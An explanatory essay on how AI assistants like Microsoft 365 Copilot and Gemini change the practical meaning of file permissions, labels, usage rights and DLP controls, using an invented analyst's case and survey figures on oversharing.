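# How AI assistants change what access permissions mean

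## What a permission says and what an assistant does with it

An access permission is a rule that sets who may do what with a piece of information, such as read a file or copy text from it. Organisations rely on these rules to keep salaries, contracts, investigations and unannounced plans from most of their own staff. Some familiar types of rule developed when people opened one file at a time. View-only lets a person read a document but not copy it, redaction removes the protected parts before release, summary-only provides a summary instead of the records, and need-to-know limits information to people whose task requires it.

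Many organisations now also run an AI assistant, a language model connected to their files, mail and chats that answers questions for a signed-in user. A prominent example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft says Copilot reaches only data that the user already has permission to access. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts still worry because of how much employees have permission to see. Microsoft and the experts can both be right, because permissions are only one part of a person's practical access, which is what they can find out given their permissions, tools and time. An assistant gives people a new tool and changes how long it takes to find things, but their permissions stay the same.

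### Person, operation, item

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave a general model of how a computer decides who may do what. Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every file. (Lampson's rows stand for "domains", contexts with their own powers, of which a user's account is a simple case.) Each cell lists the operations that this user may perform on this file, such as "read" or "write". Most cells are empty, so a system can store only the filled ones, each as a triple of person, item and permitted operations. With A[p, x] for the cell where person p's row meets item x's column, the rule for reading is:

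p may read x if and only if "read" is in A[p, x].

When someone double-clicks a file, the system looks up that one cell and refuses access if the word is missing. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared this check to a guard at a door in an otherwise impenetrable wall, and they wanted the guard to examine every request for every object. But once someone has the file's contents, nothing in the table restricts what they work out from them or tell a colleague.

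Office systems implement the model with access lists and add other controls. An access list is the table's column for a single file, showing who may use the file and what each person may do. The entries are often groups, such as "all staff", and a file usually inherits the list of the folder or site that contains it.

In addition to the access list, an encrypted file can have usage rights, which limit what a person who can open it may do with it. In Microsoft's scheme, VIEW allows a person to open and read the document, EXTRACT allows copying from it, and separate rights cover printing and forwarding. VIEW and EXTRACT also apply to AI apps. An assistant may summarise the file for a user who has EXTRACT, but may only offer a link if the user has VIEW alone.

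A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on a file or email. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares it to a stamp. Each organisation chooses its own labels, and an item can have only one at a time. The label stays with the item wherever it is saved, and is stored in clear text so that other programs can read it. An administrator can set a label to encrypt the file or add a watermark. Some labels only mark the item, so a document labelled "Confidential" may not be restricted at all.

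A data loss prevention (DLP) rule blocks certain actions on content that has a given label or contains a given kind of data. One of Microsoft's examples stops an employee from pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT. Microsoft also offers a kind of rule for Copilot that keeps the content of files with chosen labels out of the assistant's answers, although the files can still appear in the citations.

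### Dana's files

Dana is an invented analyst in the purchasing department of an invented manufacturer. Her account can reach thousands of ordinary documents and, among them, these:

- A board paper that proposes to close the Leeds warehouse. Last year a secretary saved it on a project site open to all staff, and then forgot it. The words "Board members only" stand on its first page, but it has no sensitivity label. Dana has never seen it.
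- A supplier contract that Dana may view but not copy. Her usage rights include VIEW and leave out EXTRACT.
- A report on an internal investigation, with black bars over the names of the complainant and the witnesses. Dates, departments and job duties remain legible.
- A page of average salaries, one figure per team. Dana cannot open the payroll file behind it.
- Several harmless records: the finance director's trips to Rotterdam, an invoice from a law firm that specialises in takeovers, room bookings for a "Project Heron", and a request to compare two companies' email systems. None mentions a merger. Together they point to one.

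Dana isn't trying to get any of this. She is about to renew a packaging order, and she asks the assistant what the plans are for the Leeds warehouse next year.

### One question, step by step

Dana signs in before she uses Copilot, which has the same sign-in controls as the rest of Microsoft 365. Her employer may also require a second proof of identity and an approved device. Each prompt then runs in what Microsoft calls the security context of the user who starts it. In Lampson's terms, signing in selects a row of the table.

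Copilot then searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a company's mail, files and chats, and through what Microsoft calls a semantic index. The index represents text as vectors, long lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In Microsoft's example, a user wants the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search widens to related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Dana's board paper is titled "Northern site rationalisation" and uses "distribution centre" where she typed "warehouse". A search by meaning has a good chance of finding the paper, which a keyword search could easily miss.

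The index covers the whole organisation, but Copilot shows a result only to a user who already has access to the source. New documents on a site that two or more people can open enter this index in a daily update. The secretary put the board paper on such a site, so it is in the index. A link that works for everyone in the company would not by itself have put it there; a file shared that way joins a person's own index only after that person follows the link. Dana's row gives her "read" on the paper, so the check lets it through.

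Copilot then adds the passages it has found to Dana's question and sends the combined text to the language model. Microsoft calls this grounding. The combined text is the model's context, the material it uses to write this one answer. It may include lines from the board paper, a colleague's email and last month's meeting notes, and the model processes them all as one body of text.

The model produces a reply, which Copilot processes once more using Graph and the index. Dana then sees three sentences, with a citation, saying that the board is considering whether to close the Leeds site in the autumn. Copilot also keeps the exchange in her chat history. Each check along the way gave the result that the access list required.

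### Source items and derived text

Dana's three sentences are derived text, which is new text that an assistant makes from source items. The check covered her access to the board paper, but it could not cover anyone's access to the reply, which did not exist yet. If she pastes the reply into a document, that document usually gets the access list of the folder she saves it in, not that of the board paper.

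Labels close part of this gap. According to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, they "don't apply to prompts or responses directly", but the chat displays the highest-priority label among its sources, and a new document that Copilot creates from labelled items takes on that label and its protection settings. If the sources have no label, the output has none either, unless the app or an existing policy adds one. This applies to Dana, because the secretary never labelled the paper.

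Saltzer and Schroeder described this principle half a century ago in ADEPT, a system that tracked the classification of all the data used to create a file and gave the file the highest of those levels. They also thought such mechanisms rare and incomplete, and Microsoft lists gaps that remain in Copilot's version. Items do not inherit the label of the team or site that holds them, so a summary of chat messages from a "Confidential" team shows no label. The label on a meeting invitation covers its body but not its date or recipients. If a file is encrypted but unlabelled, new items created from it do not automatically inherit the protection. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns that if an organisation sets no rules for label inheritance, careless or hostile users can have an assistant restate labelled content as unlabelled text, which DLP rules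 then fail to catch.

Even if an assistant's output always inherited the highest label among its sources, a sensitive conclusion could still get too low a label. If the assistant concludes from several harmless records, all labeled "General", that the company is about to merge, the paragraph saying so is also labeled "General".

The audience for a piece of derived text, meaning everyone who will be able to read it, can also be wider than the one person whose permissions the system checked. Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, checks only the rights of the member who asks, so it can summarise a file for people who have no permission to open it. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators switch the agent off. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for a stricter rule, under which every user involved in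 the interaction must be on the access lists. That would fix the channel problem but would not cover a conclusion that appears in no source. *Permit* (2026) names the model's ability to recombine or infer information as a way to get around filters on the documents it receives.

### Four assumptions behind older permissions

Permissions worked tolerably well for decades without covering derived text, because other things limited what people could access in practice. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged this in passing when they listed contracts, barbed wire fences and ignorance among the outside mechanisms that can provide some protection.

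Ignorance was a good safeguard as long as finding things took effort. Security engineers call the effort needed to get round a barrier its work factor, which they compare with a potential attacker's resources. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough to stop a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. Dana wasn't attacking anything, so the comparison is loose, but the board paper had a work factor too. To come across it unaided, she would have had to find a project site unrelated to her job and recognise an opaque title. With the assistant, it took one question, which she asked for another reason. Microsoft itself says that the power and speed with which AI surfaces content amplify the problem of oversharing, its term for permissions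 wider than anyone intended.

People also read slowly, so in practice they could use only a small part of a broad permission. Suppose Dana may open 40,000 documents and needs ten minutes for each. Reading them all would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. An assistant searches an index built in advance and picks out the passages closest to her question, rather than reading every document each time. Dana's reading speed therefore no longer limits how much material can bear on a single answer.

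The table also makes a third assumption, that access can be judged one item at a time. The check looks at one cell, and the person who sets a permission usually considers one item, for example deciding that a room booking is harmless and all staff may see it. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise divided stored information into separate portions, each with uniform protection, and concentrated on direct access to them. They recognized that a user might also gain access indirectly, by asking a database for the average of numbers that the user may not see. They found no reason in principle to treat indirect access differently, but it required very different machinery. They mentioned files that, like Dana's salary page, release statistics but no individual entries, and left the problem for research. An assistant makes indirect access routine. Microsoft promotes Work IQ, the part of Copilot that draws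 on a user's mail, files, chats and meetings, for its ability to combine signals from many places and identify risks and missing information. This is useful to a purchasing analyst, but nobody considered it when they opened the room bookings, travel records and invoices to all staff.

Finally, older permissions assume that people will keep what they read to themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tax adviser, who needs a client's income figures but must not give them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. An officer who reads a page marked "Top Secret" is under the same kind of restriction. Nothing physically prevents either of them from talking, so the rule depends on their knowing that the information is restricted. Anyone who opened the board paper would have seen "Board members only" at the top, but Dana has seen only three sentences in a chat window. If she copies them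 into an email to the packaging supplier to explain why next year's order may be smaller, neither she nor the supplier will have seen the notice.

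## Files people were allowed to open but never found

Dana had permission to open the board paper throughout the past year, but it was not findable. A file is findable here if a person would come across it with the tools they have and the time they are willing to spend. In a large organisation, most staff have permission to open far more files than they could find by hand.

Reading all 40,000 documents within Dana's reach would take years, but to look for one paper she need only open each file long enough to see what it is. At 30 seconds each:

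40,000 × 30 seconds = 1,200,000 seconds ≈ 333 hours

That is more than eight weeks of full-time work. If she opened the files in random order, it would take her about 167 hours on average to reach the paper, while the assistant needed only one question to find it. She also had no reason to start looking, since she didn't know there was anything to find.

The gap widens when we count everyone who has the same permission. Suppose the manufacturer has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stumbling on the paper in a given year. On average, one employee would find it every twenty years. If one employee in a hundred instead asks an assistant about Leeds each year and gets the paper in reply, 50 would find it each year, with the same access list. These probabilities are invented.

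### How access becomes too wide

Oversharing mostly comes from settings that save someone time. In *From Oversharing to Optimization* (2024), alexpozin of Microsoft lists five common causes in SharePoint, the Microsoft 365 service that stores an organisation's shared sites and files:

- The privacy setting of a site admits everyone in the organisation.
- The default choice in the sharing menu is "everyone", and people in a hurry leave it there.
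- Someone adds the ready-made group "everyone except external users", which covers the whole staff.
- A file's permissions no longer match those of its site. This can happen when someone shares a single file from a restricted site more widely. The file then has an access list of its own, and later restrictions on the site may not reach it.
- Sites and files have no sensitivity label, so no policy attached to a label limits how people share them.

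Microsoft says a person must use a company-wide link before Copilot can find the file for them. But when someone sends the link by email or in a Teams chat, the system treats it as already used by each individual recipient, up to 100 of them. If a manager emails a link to thirty people by name, Copilot can find the file for all thirty, including those who never opened the message. People often blame company-wide links more broadly, and *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), advice from the administrators' blog Office 365 IT Pros, says in passing that such links automatically make information available to Copilot, which contradicts Microsoft's account.

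A company-wide link and the all-staff group can give the same 5,000 people access to a file, but only sharing with the group makes the file findable for all of them at once. In the question thread of an online event posted by Sarah_Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee explained that Copilot returns content shared with this group unless an administrator has restricted search. This difference may be why Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* recommends allowing company-wide links rather than forcing employees to add large groups.

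For years none of this seemed to do much harm, because finding the files took a lot of effort. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, told John that the designers of permission systems assumed overly curious people would give up if searching was hard enough. Software keeps searching because it does not get tired or frustrated.

Being hard to find had failed to protect files before, though. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) describes the upheaval over Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that was uncannily good at showing users sensitive documents. It is also hard to know how much people had already found on their own without telling anyone. One reader of Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024), which relayed a press report, doubted that employees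 who had read the chief executive's email would mention it.

### What organisations report

Microsoft describes oversharing as one of the most common risks organisations face when they deploy Copilot. An example from its 2024 Ignite conference, which alexpozin retells, closely resembles Dana's case. An employee asks about the organisation's structure and gets confidential details of a coming reorganisation.

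Figures on how common this is come mostly from companies that sell software to prevent it. CoreView's press release *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot over concerns AI could expose confidential* (2026) reports a survey of 279 IT and security decision-makers, 86% of them in the United States. In the survey, 66% said their organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential SharePoint data. The press release, which also promotes CoreView's own product for repairing SharePoint permissions, says that 73% of enterprises are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) instead gives 73% as the share of the delaying organisations that blamed this worry for the delay. Either way, the figure measures concern rather than actual exposure.

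There is other evidence that the delays are real. Finnegan reports that in an earlier survey by Gartner, a research firm, 40% of 132 IT leaders said oversharing had delayed their Copilot rollout by three months or more. That is well below CoreView's two-thirds, but Gartner asked a narrower question, and neither sample is large.

Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, commissioned a survey of 327 decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, while only 43% had first completed a thorough review of permissions. It also reports that 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction. This is not necessarily a fault, since some content, such as the holiday policy,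 is meant for everyone. Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) gives a better indication of a problem, with 58% admitting that departments can currently open confidential content they should not see.

Syskit compares this with another answer, in which 91% were confident that AI would show users only content they are authorised to see, and treats the difference as misplaced confidence. But both answers can be true, because an assistant can follow every access list exactly and still show a confidential file to the wrong department if the list includes that department.

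Nine in ten of the survey's respondents had experienced or suspected a security incident in the past two years, and 39% had confirmed one. Poireault notes that the question covered any incident respondents attributed to misconfiguration or excessive permissions. The answers therefore don't show how many incidents involved an assistant.

Few organisations have described such an incident under their own names. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access, but John's article names no company. Slashdot relayed a report in which some customers found that Copilot let employees read an executive's inbox, but the customers are also anonymous.

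The Australian government has been more open. Its Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial in the first half of 2024 in which more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies used Copilot, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* records that some participants could reach documents they should not have had permission to access, and that Copilot surfaced sensitive data that staff had not classified or stored properly. The agency representative who described such finds did so anonymously. Employers gain little by announcing that their staff have read the salary file, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence of how often this happens.

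### The argument that nothing has changed

The same Australian representative called the finds "a governance and data management issue - not a Copilot issue". Taken further, the thought becomes an argument that assistants make no difference to confidentiality at all:

1. The assistant shows users only what they have permission to view.
2. Users could already view anything they have permission to view.
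3. So the assistant shows users nothing that they could not view before.
4. Confidentiality depends only on what users can view.
5. So the assistant leaves confidentiality as it was.

The opening premise holds when the software works. Even the early 2026 fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails involved messages in users' own folders.

The argument seems to work only because the meaning of "could" and "can" shifts halfway through, from permission to practical ability. If both words refer to permission, users could already view everything the assistant shows them, but confidentiality doesn't depend only on what they can view. The manufacturer wants to keep the Leeds closure quiet until it is announced, and whether it succeeds depends on how many people learn of it. In the example above, that number rose from 0.05 a year to 50 while every permission stayed the same. If both words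 refer to practical ability, confidentiality may well depend on what users can view, but Dana could not already view the board paper in any useful sense, because she would have had to spend weeks searching for something she didn't know existed.

The assistant grants no new permissions, so whoever set them too wide is responsible for the error and is the person to ask to fix it. The assistant may still have made the fix more urgent.

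### Practical obscurity

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The FBI held "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms.

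Many of the events on a rap sheet are already on public record somewhere, so the journalists argued that Medico had hardly any privacy left to lose. The Court ruled against them without dissent. It saw "a vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country, and a computerised summary held in one place. It held that Medico had an interest in the "practical obscurity" of this information, and that releasing the sheet would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

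The ruling interprets one exemption in a disclosure law, and it protects a person's privacy rather than a company's plans. It does not require employers to do anything about forgotten files. But its reasoning is still relevant, because it rejects the inference that if anyone may look something up, nothing is lost by making it easy to find. That inference is just as doubtful for a salary file on an open site as for an arrest record in a county archive.

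Many administrators reply that the hidden access was always a fault, and that a company should fix it instead of regretting the loss of the obscurity that concealed it. Office 365 IT Pros wrote that "Delve was never the problem" and blamed careless permissions. This view follows Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle that every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, and Dana's job does not require board papers. One commenter on Slashdot compared hiding the files to taking down the sign above a public fountain that dispenses poison. Obscurity also gave little protection against anyone determined. An employee who means to sell the company's plans may be willing to spend 333 hours searching, or may write a script to do it.

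This reply is convincing for the board paper, because nobody meant the whole staff to have access to it. It is weaker for files that people shared widely on purpose. Imagine that the manufacturer's engineers made ten years of project reviews readable by everyone, so that colleagues could learn from past mistakes. A few reviews contain blunt remarks about named employees. Wide access was a reasonable trade-off when hardly anyone would read those pages. Now a new manager who asks an assistant how a certain engineer performed may get the remarks in seconds. The engineers' original choice was not a mistake, but its consequences have changed, so they need to reconsider it.

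Repairing permissions also takes time. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations postponed or limited reviews of user access because the reviews take too long. In Syskit's survey, only 4% of organisations could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and Poireault reports that 55% would need a day or more. Such a report only lists who has access, so someone must still decide who should have it.

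### Repairs that act on search

Microsoft therefore offers controls that make files harder to find without changing their permissions. The earliest for Copilot, Restricted SharePoint Search, lets administrators limit organisation-wide search to a list of approved sites. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), the list can hold at most 100 sites. Microsoft has blocked new use of the feature since July 2026 and will retire it by the end of January 2027.

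Its replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, instead has administrators list the sites to hide. When an administrator selects a site, SharePoint adds a flag to the index entry of every file on it, and Copilot skips flagged files when it looks for material. The files stay in the index, so legal and compliance searches still reach them. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that updating the index can take more than a week for a site with over 500,000 items.

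The feature originally made an exception for files that a user had recently worked with. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove this exception and the Copilot buttons on restricted sites. The change hides files more thoroughly but inconveniences users, who can no longer find a file through Copilot even if they edited it yesterday. Microsoft cautions that overusing the feature leaves Copilot with less material, which makes its answers inaccurate or incomplete. Office 365 IT Pros nevertheless advise administrators to hide any doubtful site at the start and unhide it later if the business needs it, because users who have seen one leak will be slow to trust Copilot again.

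If the manufacturer hid the project site, the assistant would stop citing the board paper to Dana, but she would still have permission to read it. She could open it from a link, or visit the site and use the search box there, which the restriction does not affect. According to Microsoft, Copilot in Word can still summarise a document the user already has open. The restriction also cannot cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files, so if a colleague had saved a copy there and shared it widely, the copy would remain findable. In effect, the restriction restores practical obscurity. Microsoft presents it as a way to gain time to correct permissions.

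Someone must also know which sites to hide. Office 365 IT Pros recommend listing confidential sites, but an administrator would have no reason to list the ordinary project site where the secretary left the unlabeled board paper. A report on sites open to all staff would be more likely to include it, though perhaps among hundreds of harmless ones.

Restricted Access Control goes further by changing who can open the files. Ke and Minasyan (2026) explain in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* that it limits a whole site to a chosen group, even where someone has shared individual files more widely, and that the limit also applies to Copilot. If the manufacturer chose the project team as that group, Dana could no longer open the board paper by any route. The project team still could, although the paper is for board members only, so someone would have to move the file or correct its access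 list.

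## View-only: reading without copying

Correcting an access list would keep Dana away from a board paper that nobody meant her to see. Her supplier contract is different, because someone deliberately gave her VIEW without EXTRACT so that she could read it but not copy it. That instruction was clear enough when copying meant selecting text and pasting it elsewhere. It is less clear how it applies to an assistant, which could tell Dana what the contract provides without reproducing a sentence of it.

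The answer depends on what the restriction is for. View-only can mean at least three things:

- Eyes only: the permitted person may read the document, and no other person or program may.
- No exact copy: the reader may not reproduce the document's words or take a picture of them, but may use what they learn.
- Nothing kept: once the session ends, the reader may not have a record of the content in any form.

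Real rules often combine these restrictions. In February 2026, the US Justice Department let members of Congress read unredacted files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to Axios' *Why Congress gets to see unredacted Epstein files* (2026), lawmakers had to read them on computers in a department reading room, without their staff or their own devices, but could take notes. They could not make electronic copies, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The department thus imposed "eyes only" and "no exact copy", but not "nothing kept".

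### Five ways to use the contract

Suppose the contract is in German and Dana has view-only access. She might listen to it through a screen reader, software that reads text aloud for blind people. She might also run it through translation software, take notes by hand, write a paraphrase, or ask an assistant for a summary.

| | Eyes only | No exact copy | Nothing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Only with an exception | Allowed | Allowed |
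| Translation by software | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed if nothing saves it |
| Handwritten notes | Allowed if nobody else reads them | Allowed unless word for word | Not allowed |
| Dana's own paraphrase | Allowed if nobody else reads it | Allowed | Allowed only in her head |
| Assistant's summary | Not allowed | Allowed unless it quotes | Allowed if nothing saves it |

A literal "eyes only" rule shuts out blind employees, which few employers can intend. The rule needs an exception for software that passes the text unchanged to the one permitted person. But a screen reader must obtain the text to speak it, and a program that obtains text can usually save it. Microsoft's *Apply Information Rights Management (IRM) to a list or library* describes a SharePoint setting with a single check box for both scripts and screen readers, and warns that ticking it could let users run code to extract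 a document's contents.

Microsoft's newer list of usage rights separates access by programs from copying. The Allow Macros right covers macros and other "programmatic or remote access". The preset Viewer level in Microsoft's administration portal includes this right but not EXTRACT, the right to copy. In principle, then, some software is allowed to read a document that Copilot is not allowed to summarise.

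A translation has hardly any of the original's words but nearly all of its content, so a rule against exact copies permits it and doesn't keep the supplier's prices from spreading. Exact copies do have their own value, since a journalist can use one as proof and a competitor can reuse the drafting. But most employers who restrict a contract are probably more worried about its terms than its wording.

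The paraphrase and the summary are the hardest pair to separate. If Dana may write four lines about the contract, it is not obvious why software should be barred from writing the same four lines for her. Under "eyes only", the reason is that the text would pass through another system. The scale also differs. Dana's paraphrase takes her an hour with a dictionary, so she will write one only when she needs it, whereas an assistant could summarise every contract she may view.

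### What Microsoft and Google decided

Both companies tie an assistant's access to the reader's right to copy. Microsoft did this by extending an older rule. *Configure usage rights for Azure Information Protection*, an earlier version of Microsoft's list of rights, defines EXTRACT as copying data out of a document, including by screen capture, and does not mention AI. The current list adds summaries by AI apps, and a Microsoft reference page for developers now gives "copy/paste, summarize" as examples of extraction.

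The new definition also changed the effect of existing restrictions. If someone withheld EXTRACT from a contract's readers years ago, Copilot cannot summarise the contract for them today, even though that person could not have had Copilot in mind. That result is cautious, but where an owner granted EXTRACT so that colleagues could quote a paragraph, those colleagues can now have the whole document summarised. Usage rights alone cannot allow quoting while blocking summaries.

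Microsoft explains that Copilot does not work at all in a window where the user has opened a document with VIEW alone. An administrator who sets up an encrypting label starts from the Editor level, which includes EXTRACT, and must choose a narrower one to keep Copilot out. One such level, Restricted Editor, lets a colleague rewrite a contract but not ask Copilot about its terms. Whoever encrypts a file always keeps EXTRACT, so the contract's owner can have Copilot summarise it even when no other reader can. Microsoft also cautions that applications differ in how they apply usage rights. In its own May 2026 comparison, *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, two rival add-ins summarised an open file without the EXTRACT right.

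The owner of a file in Google Drive can choose which kinds of user may download, copy and print it. Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data* says that if the owner does not allow a user to do these things, Google's assistant Gemini cannot access the file for that user, even though the owner has shared it with them. Administrators can impose the same restriction through a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, and their setting takes priority over the owner's (Google, 2025).

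Google restricts downloading, copying and printing together, while Microsoft has a separate right for printing, so an organisation that uses Microsoft's scheme can forbid printing and still allow summaries. The companies also treat owners differently. Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files* says the restriction applies to all collaborators, including the file's owner. Gemini is not allowed to open a file for anyone under the restriction, so an owner can lose the use of Gemini on their own document. People with editing access can still copy and paste within the document. Anyone can still print in Preview mode, and in that case the restriction is tighter for the assistant than for a person.

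Neither company applies "eyes only" in full, since both let people use an assistant if they have permission to copy. But both go further than "no exact copy", because they block even summaries that repeat no phrase from the original. This is a sensible default because a summary appears in a chat window, where the usage rights on the original file no longer restrict it, and the system cannot determine in advance whether the user will ask for the gist or for every clause in order. It inconveniences people like Dana, who may write down the notice period but may not ask the assistant for it.

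### Where Microsoft's rule fails to apply

In spring 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed three situations in which Copilot can use text that the user is not allowed to copy.

The administrator of a SharePoint library, a collection of files within a site, can restrict its documents so that people with view permission cannot copy from the files they download. But SharePoint applies this restriction only when a file leaves the library. Until then, the file has no usage rights for Copilot to check, so Copilot can summarise it. An administrator who tests the restriction by downloading a file will still find that it works. To prevent summaries, Microsoft advises using a sensitivity label that encrypts the file without granting the EXTRACT right.

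Copilot Chat can return a file's content to a user who has only VIEW if someone encrypted the file separately from its label. For example, a manager might label a document "General", which applies no encryption, and then restrict copying through the permissions menu in Word. The documentation that warns of this case also contains a general statement that Copilot honours EXTRACT however someone applied it, and the two are hard to reconcile. An administrator should rely on the specific warning, which Practical 365's *Some Information Security Considerations to Note Before Deployment Begins* repeats.

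The remaining exception is in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Copilot in the side pane can draw on an encrypted document open in Word for the web in the active tab, even when the user lacks EXTRACT. The file's encryption does not prevent this, presumably because the browser is already displaying readable text. Microsoft says Copilot in Edge will not summarise a page that the organisation protects with a DLP rule. Administrators can also switch off Copilot's access to page content. If they don't configure that setting, access is on by default outside the European Union and off inside it, and users can change it themselves.

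The Edge exception appears to have still been in place in the autumn. Microsoft's *MC1187682* (2025), a notice to administrators last revised on 30 October 2026, describes a feature, off by default, that lets Copilot answer questions about several open tabs at once. The notice lists DLP rules and the browser policy as the controls that block access to a page, and does not mention usage rights.

In 2025, security testers reported getting an assistant to return text from restricted files. Tony Redmond, a Microsoft 365 specialist, replied in Office 365 IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* that the organisation could have prevented this with controls it already had, since "available mechanisms are worthless unless implemented". In Office 365 IT Pros' *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*, he added that the test assumed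 an attacker who already controlled an employee's account, in an organisation that managed permissions badly. He considered it more urgent to stop staff from uploading files to outside AI services.

Redmond is right that the test does not show Copilot giving an account more access than it already had. But he also acknowledged that two of the controls he recommended were recent. An organisation that restricted its files before those controls existed would have had to learn that the old restriction was no longer enough and then add a new one.

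### Taking the file back

Microsoft also has tools that come closer to leaving the user without a lasting copy. SharePoint library settings can make a downloaded document expire after 1 to 365 days, after which the user must confirm their credentials and download it again. A newer option ties the copy to the user's current access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Extending Protection for Confidential SharePoint Online Files* (2026) explains that SharePoint translates the user's permissions into usage rights at download, and the file then opens only if SharePoint can confirm online that the user still has access. The downloaded copy stops opening if the user leaves the site's group or someone deletes the original.

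This controls the file but not what the user learned from it. Users could always keep what they remembered or wrote down by hand. An assistant may add another record. Copilot can work with documents under this option if the user has EXTRACT, and it saves the exchange in the user's chat history. A person who loses access on Friday may still have a summary from Wednesday, unless a retention policy has deleted it. An organisation that wants nothing kept therefore has to deal with the chat history as well as the file.

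### The person with a camera

View-only access has never stopped a determined person with a camera, so a sceptic may ask why any of this matters. Microsoft's list of things its protection cannot prevent includes hand copying, retyping, photographs of the screen and other companies' screen-capture programs. Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing* warns owners that they cannot stop people from sharing a file's content in other ways. If anything, AI has made the objection stronger. Dana could photograph a thirty-page contract in a few minutes and give the pictures to an assistant on her phone, which could read, translate and summarise them.

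For a single short document, then, view-only gives little protection against someone willing to break the rules. It does better against bulk copying. House Oversight Democrats (2026), protesting about the Epstein reading room, calculated that lawmakers at its four computers would need more than seven years to check 3 million pages, even if they used every minute of its opening hours. At 45 hours a week, that works out as follows:

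4 computers × 45 hours × 52 weeks × 7 years = 65,520 hours, or about 79 seconds a page

The lawmakers had an interest in making the arrangement look unworkable, but 79 seconds is not long to check a page. They could carry information out in their notes, but their reading speed limited how much. An assistant with access to the same files would have removed most of that limit without anyone making an exact copy.

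The objection also leaves out people who mean to follow the rules. Someone who photographs a screen knows they are evading a restriction and may worry about being seen. Nothing would warn Dana that she was bypassing one if an assistant answered an ordinary question from a contract she may only view. Blocking the summary is worthwhile because it prevents that accident, even if people can still photograph the screen.

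### Dana's contract

Dana needs to know how much notice the supplier must give before raising its prices. She asks Copilot, which links to the contract but doesn't summarize it. She opens the contract in Word, finds that Copilot is unavailable there, reads for twenty minutes and writes "90 days, rises capped at 4%" on a notepad.

If the contract's owner wanted Dana to read it without sharing its contents, Copilot was right to refuse, and Dana may keep her note as long as she doesn't show it to anyone. If the owner only wanted to prevent exact copies, the refusal wasted twenty minutes of her time. The owner could prevent that delay by granting EXTRACT, but Dana could then paste the whole contract into an email. If the owner wanted her to keep nothing from the contract, Copilot's refusal was not enough, because she already broke that rule by writing on her notepad, which no usage right can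 prevent.

The result can also change with the program Dana uses, even though the owner's intention and her usage rights stay the same. If she opens the same contract in Edge, and her employer has no DLP rule for the page, Copilot may summarise it in the side pane. The browser setting allows this by default in Britain, which is outside the European Union.

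## Labels that let a person read but bar the assistant

Withholding EXTRACT keeps Copilot from summarising a file, but it also stops people from copying its contents. Sometimes an organisation wants to stop only the assistant. Suppose Dana's employer has promised a second supplier that no AI will process its price list. Dana copies figures from the list into purchase orders every week, so she needs EXTRACT.

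Microsoft's DLP rule for Copilot fits this case better. It keeps files and emails with chosen labels out of the assistant's answers, but Dana can still read, copy and print the price list.

As long as an assistant works from its user's row in Lampson's table, "read" in Dana's cell covers both of them. The DLP rule adds a second test for the assistant alone. Let L(x) be the label on item x, and B(a) the set of labels that are off limits to assistant a. Leaving encryption aside:

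a may process x for p if and only if "read" is in A[p, x] and L(x) is not in B(a).

The rule doesn't change the first test. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) explains that it neither grants nor removes user permissions. The rule also has no effect on items without a label, such as Dana's board paper. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a control planned for January 2027 for unlabelled items that an organisation's systems have already classified as sensitive. It will apply to Cowork, another Microsoft assistant.

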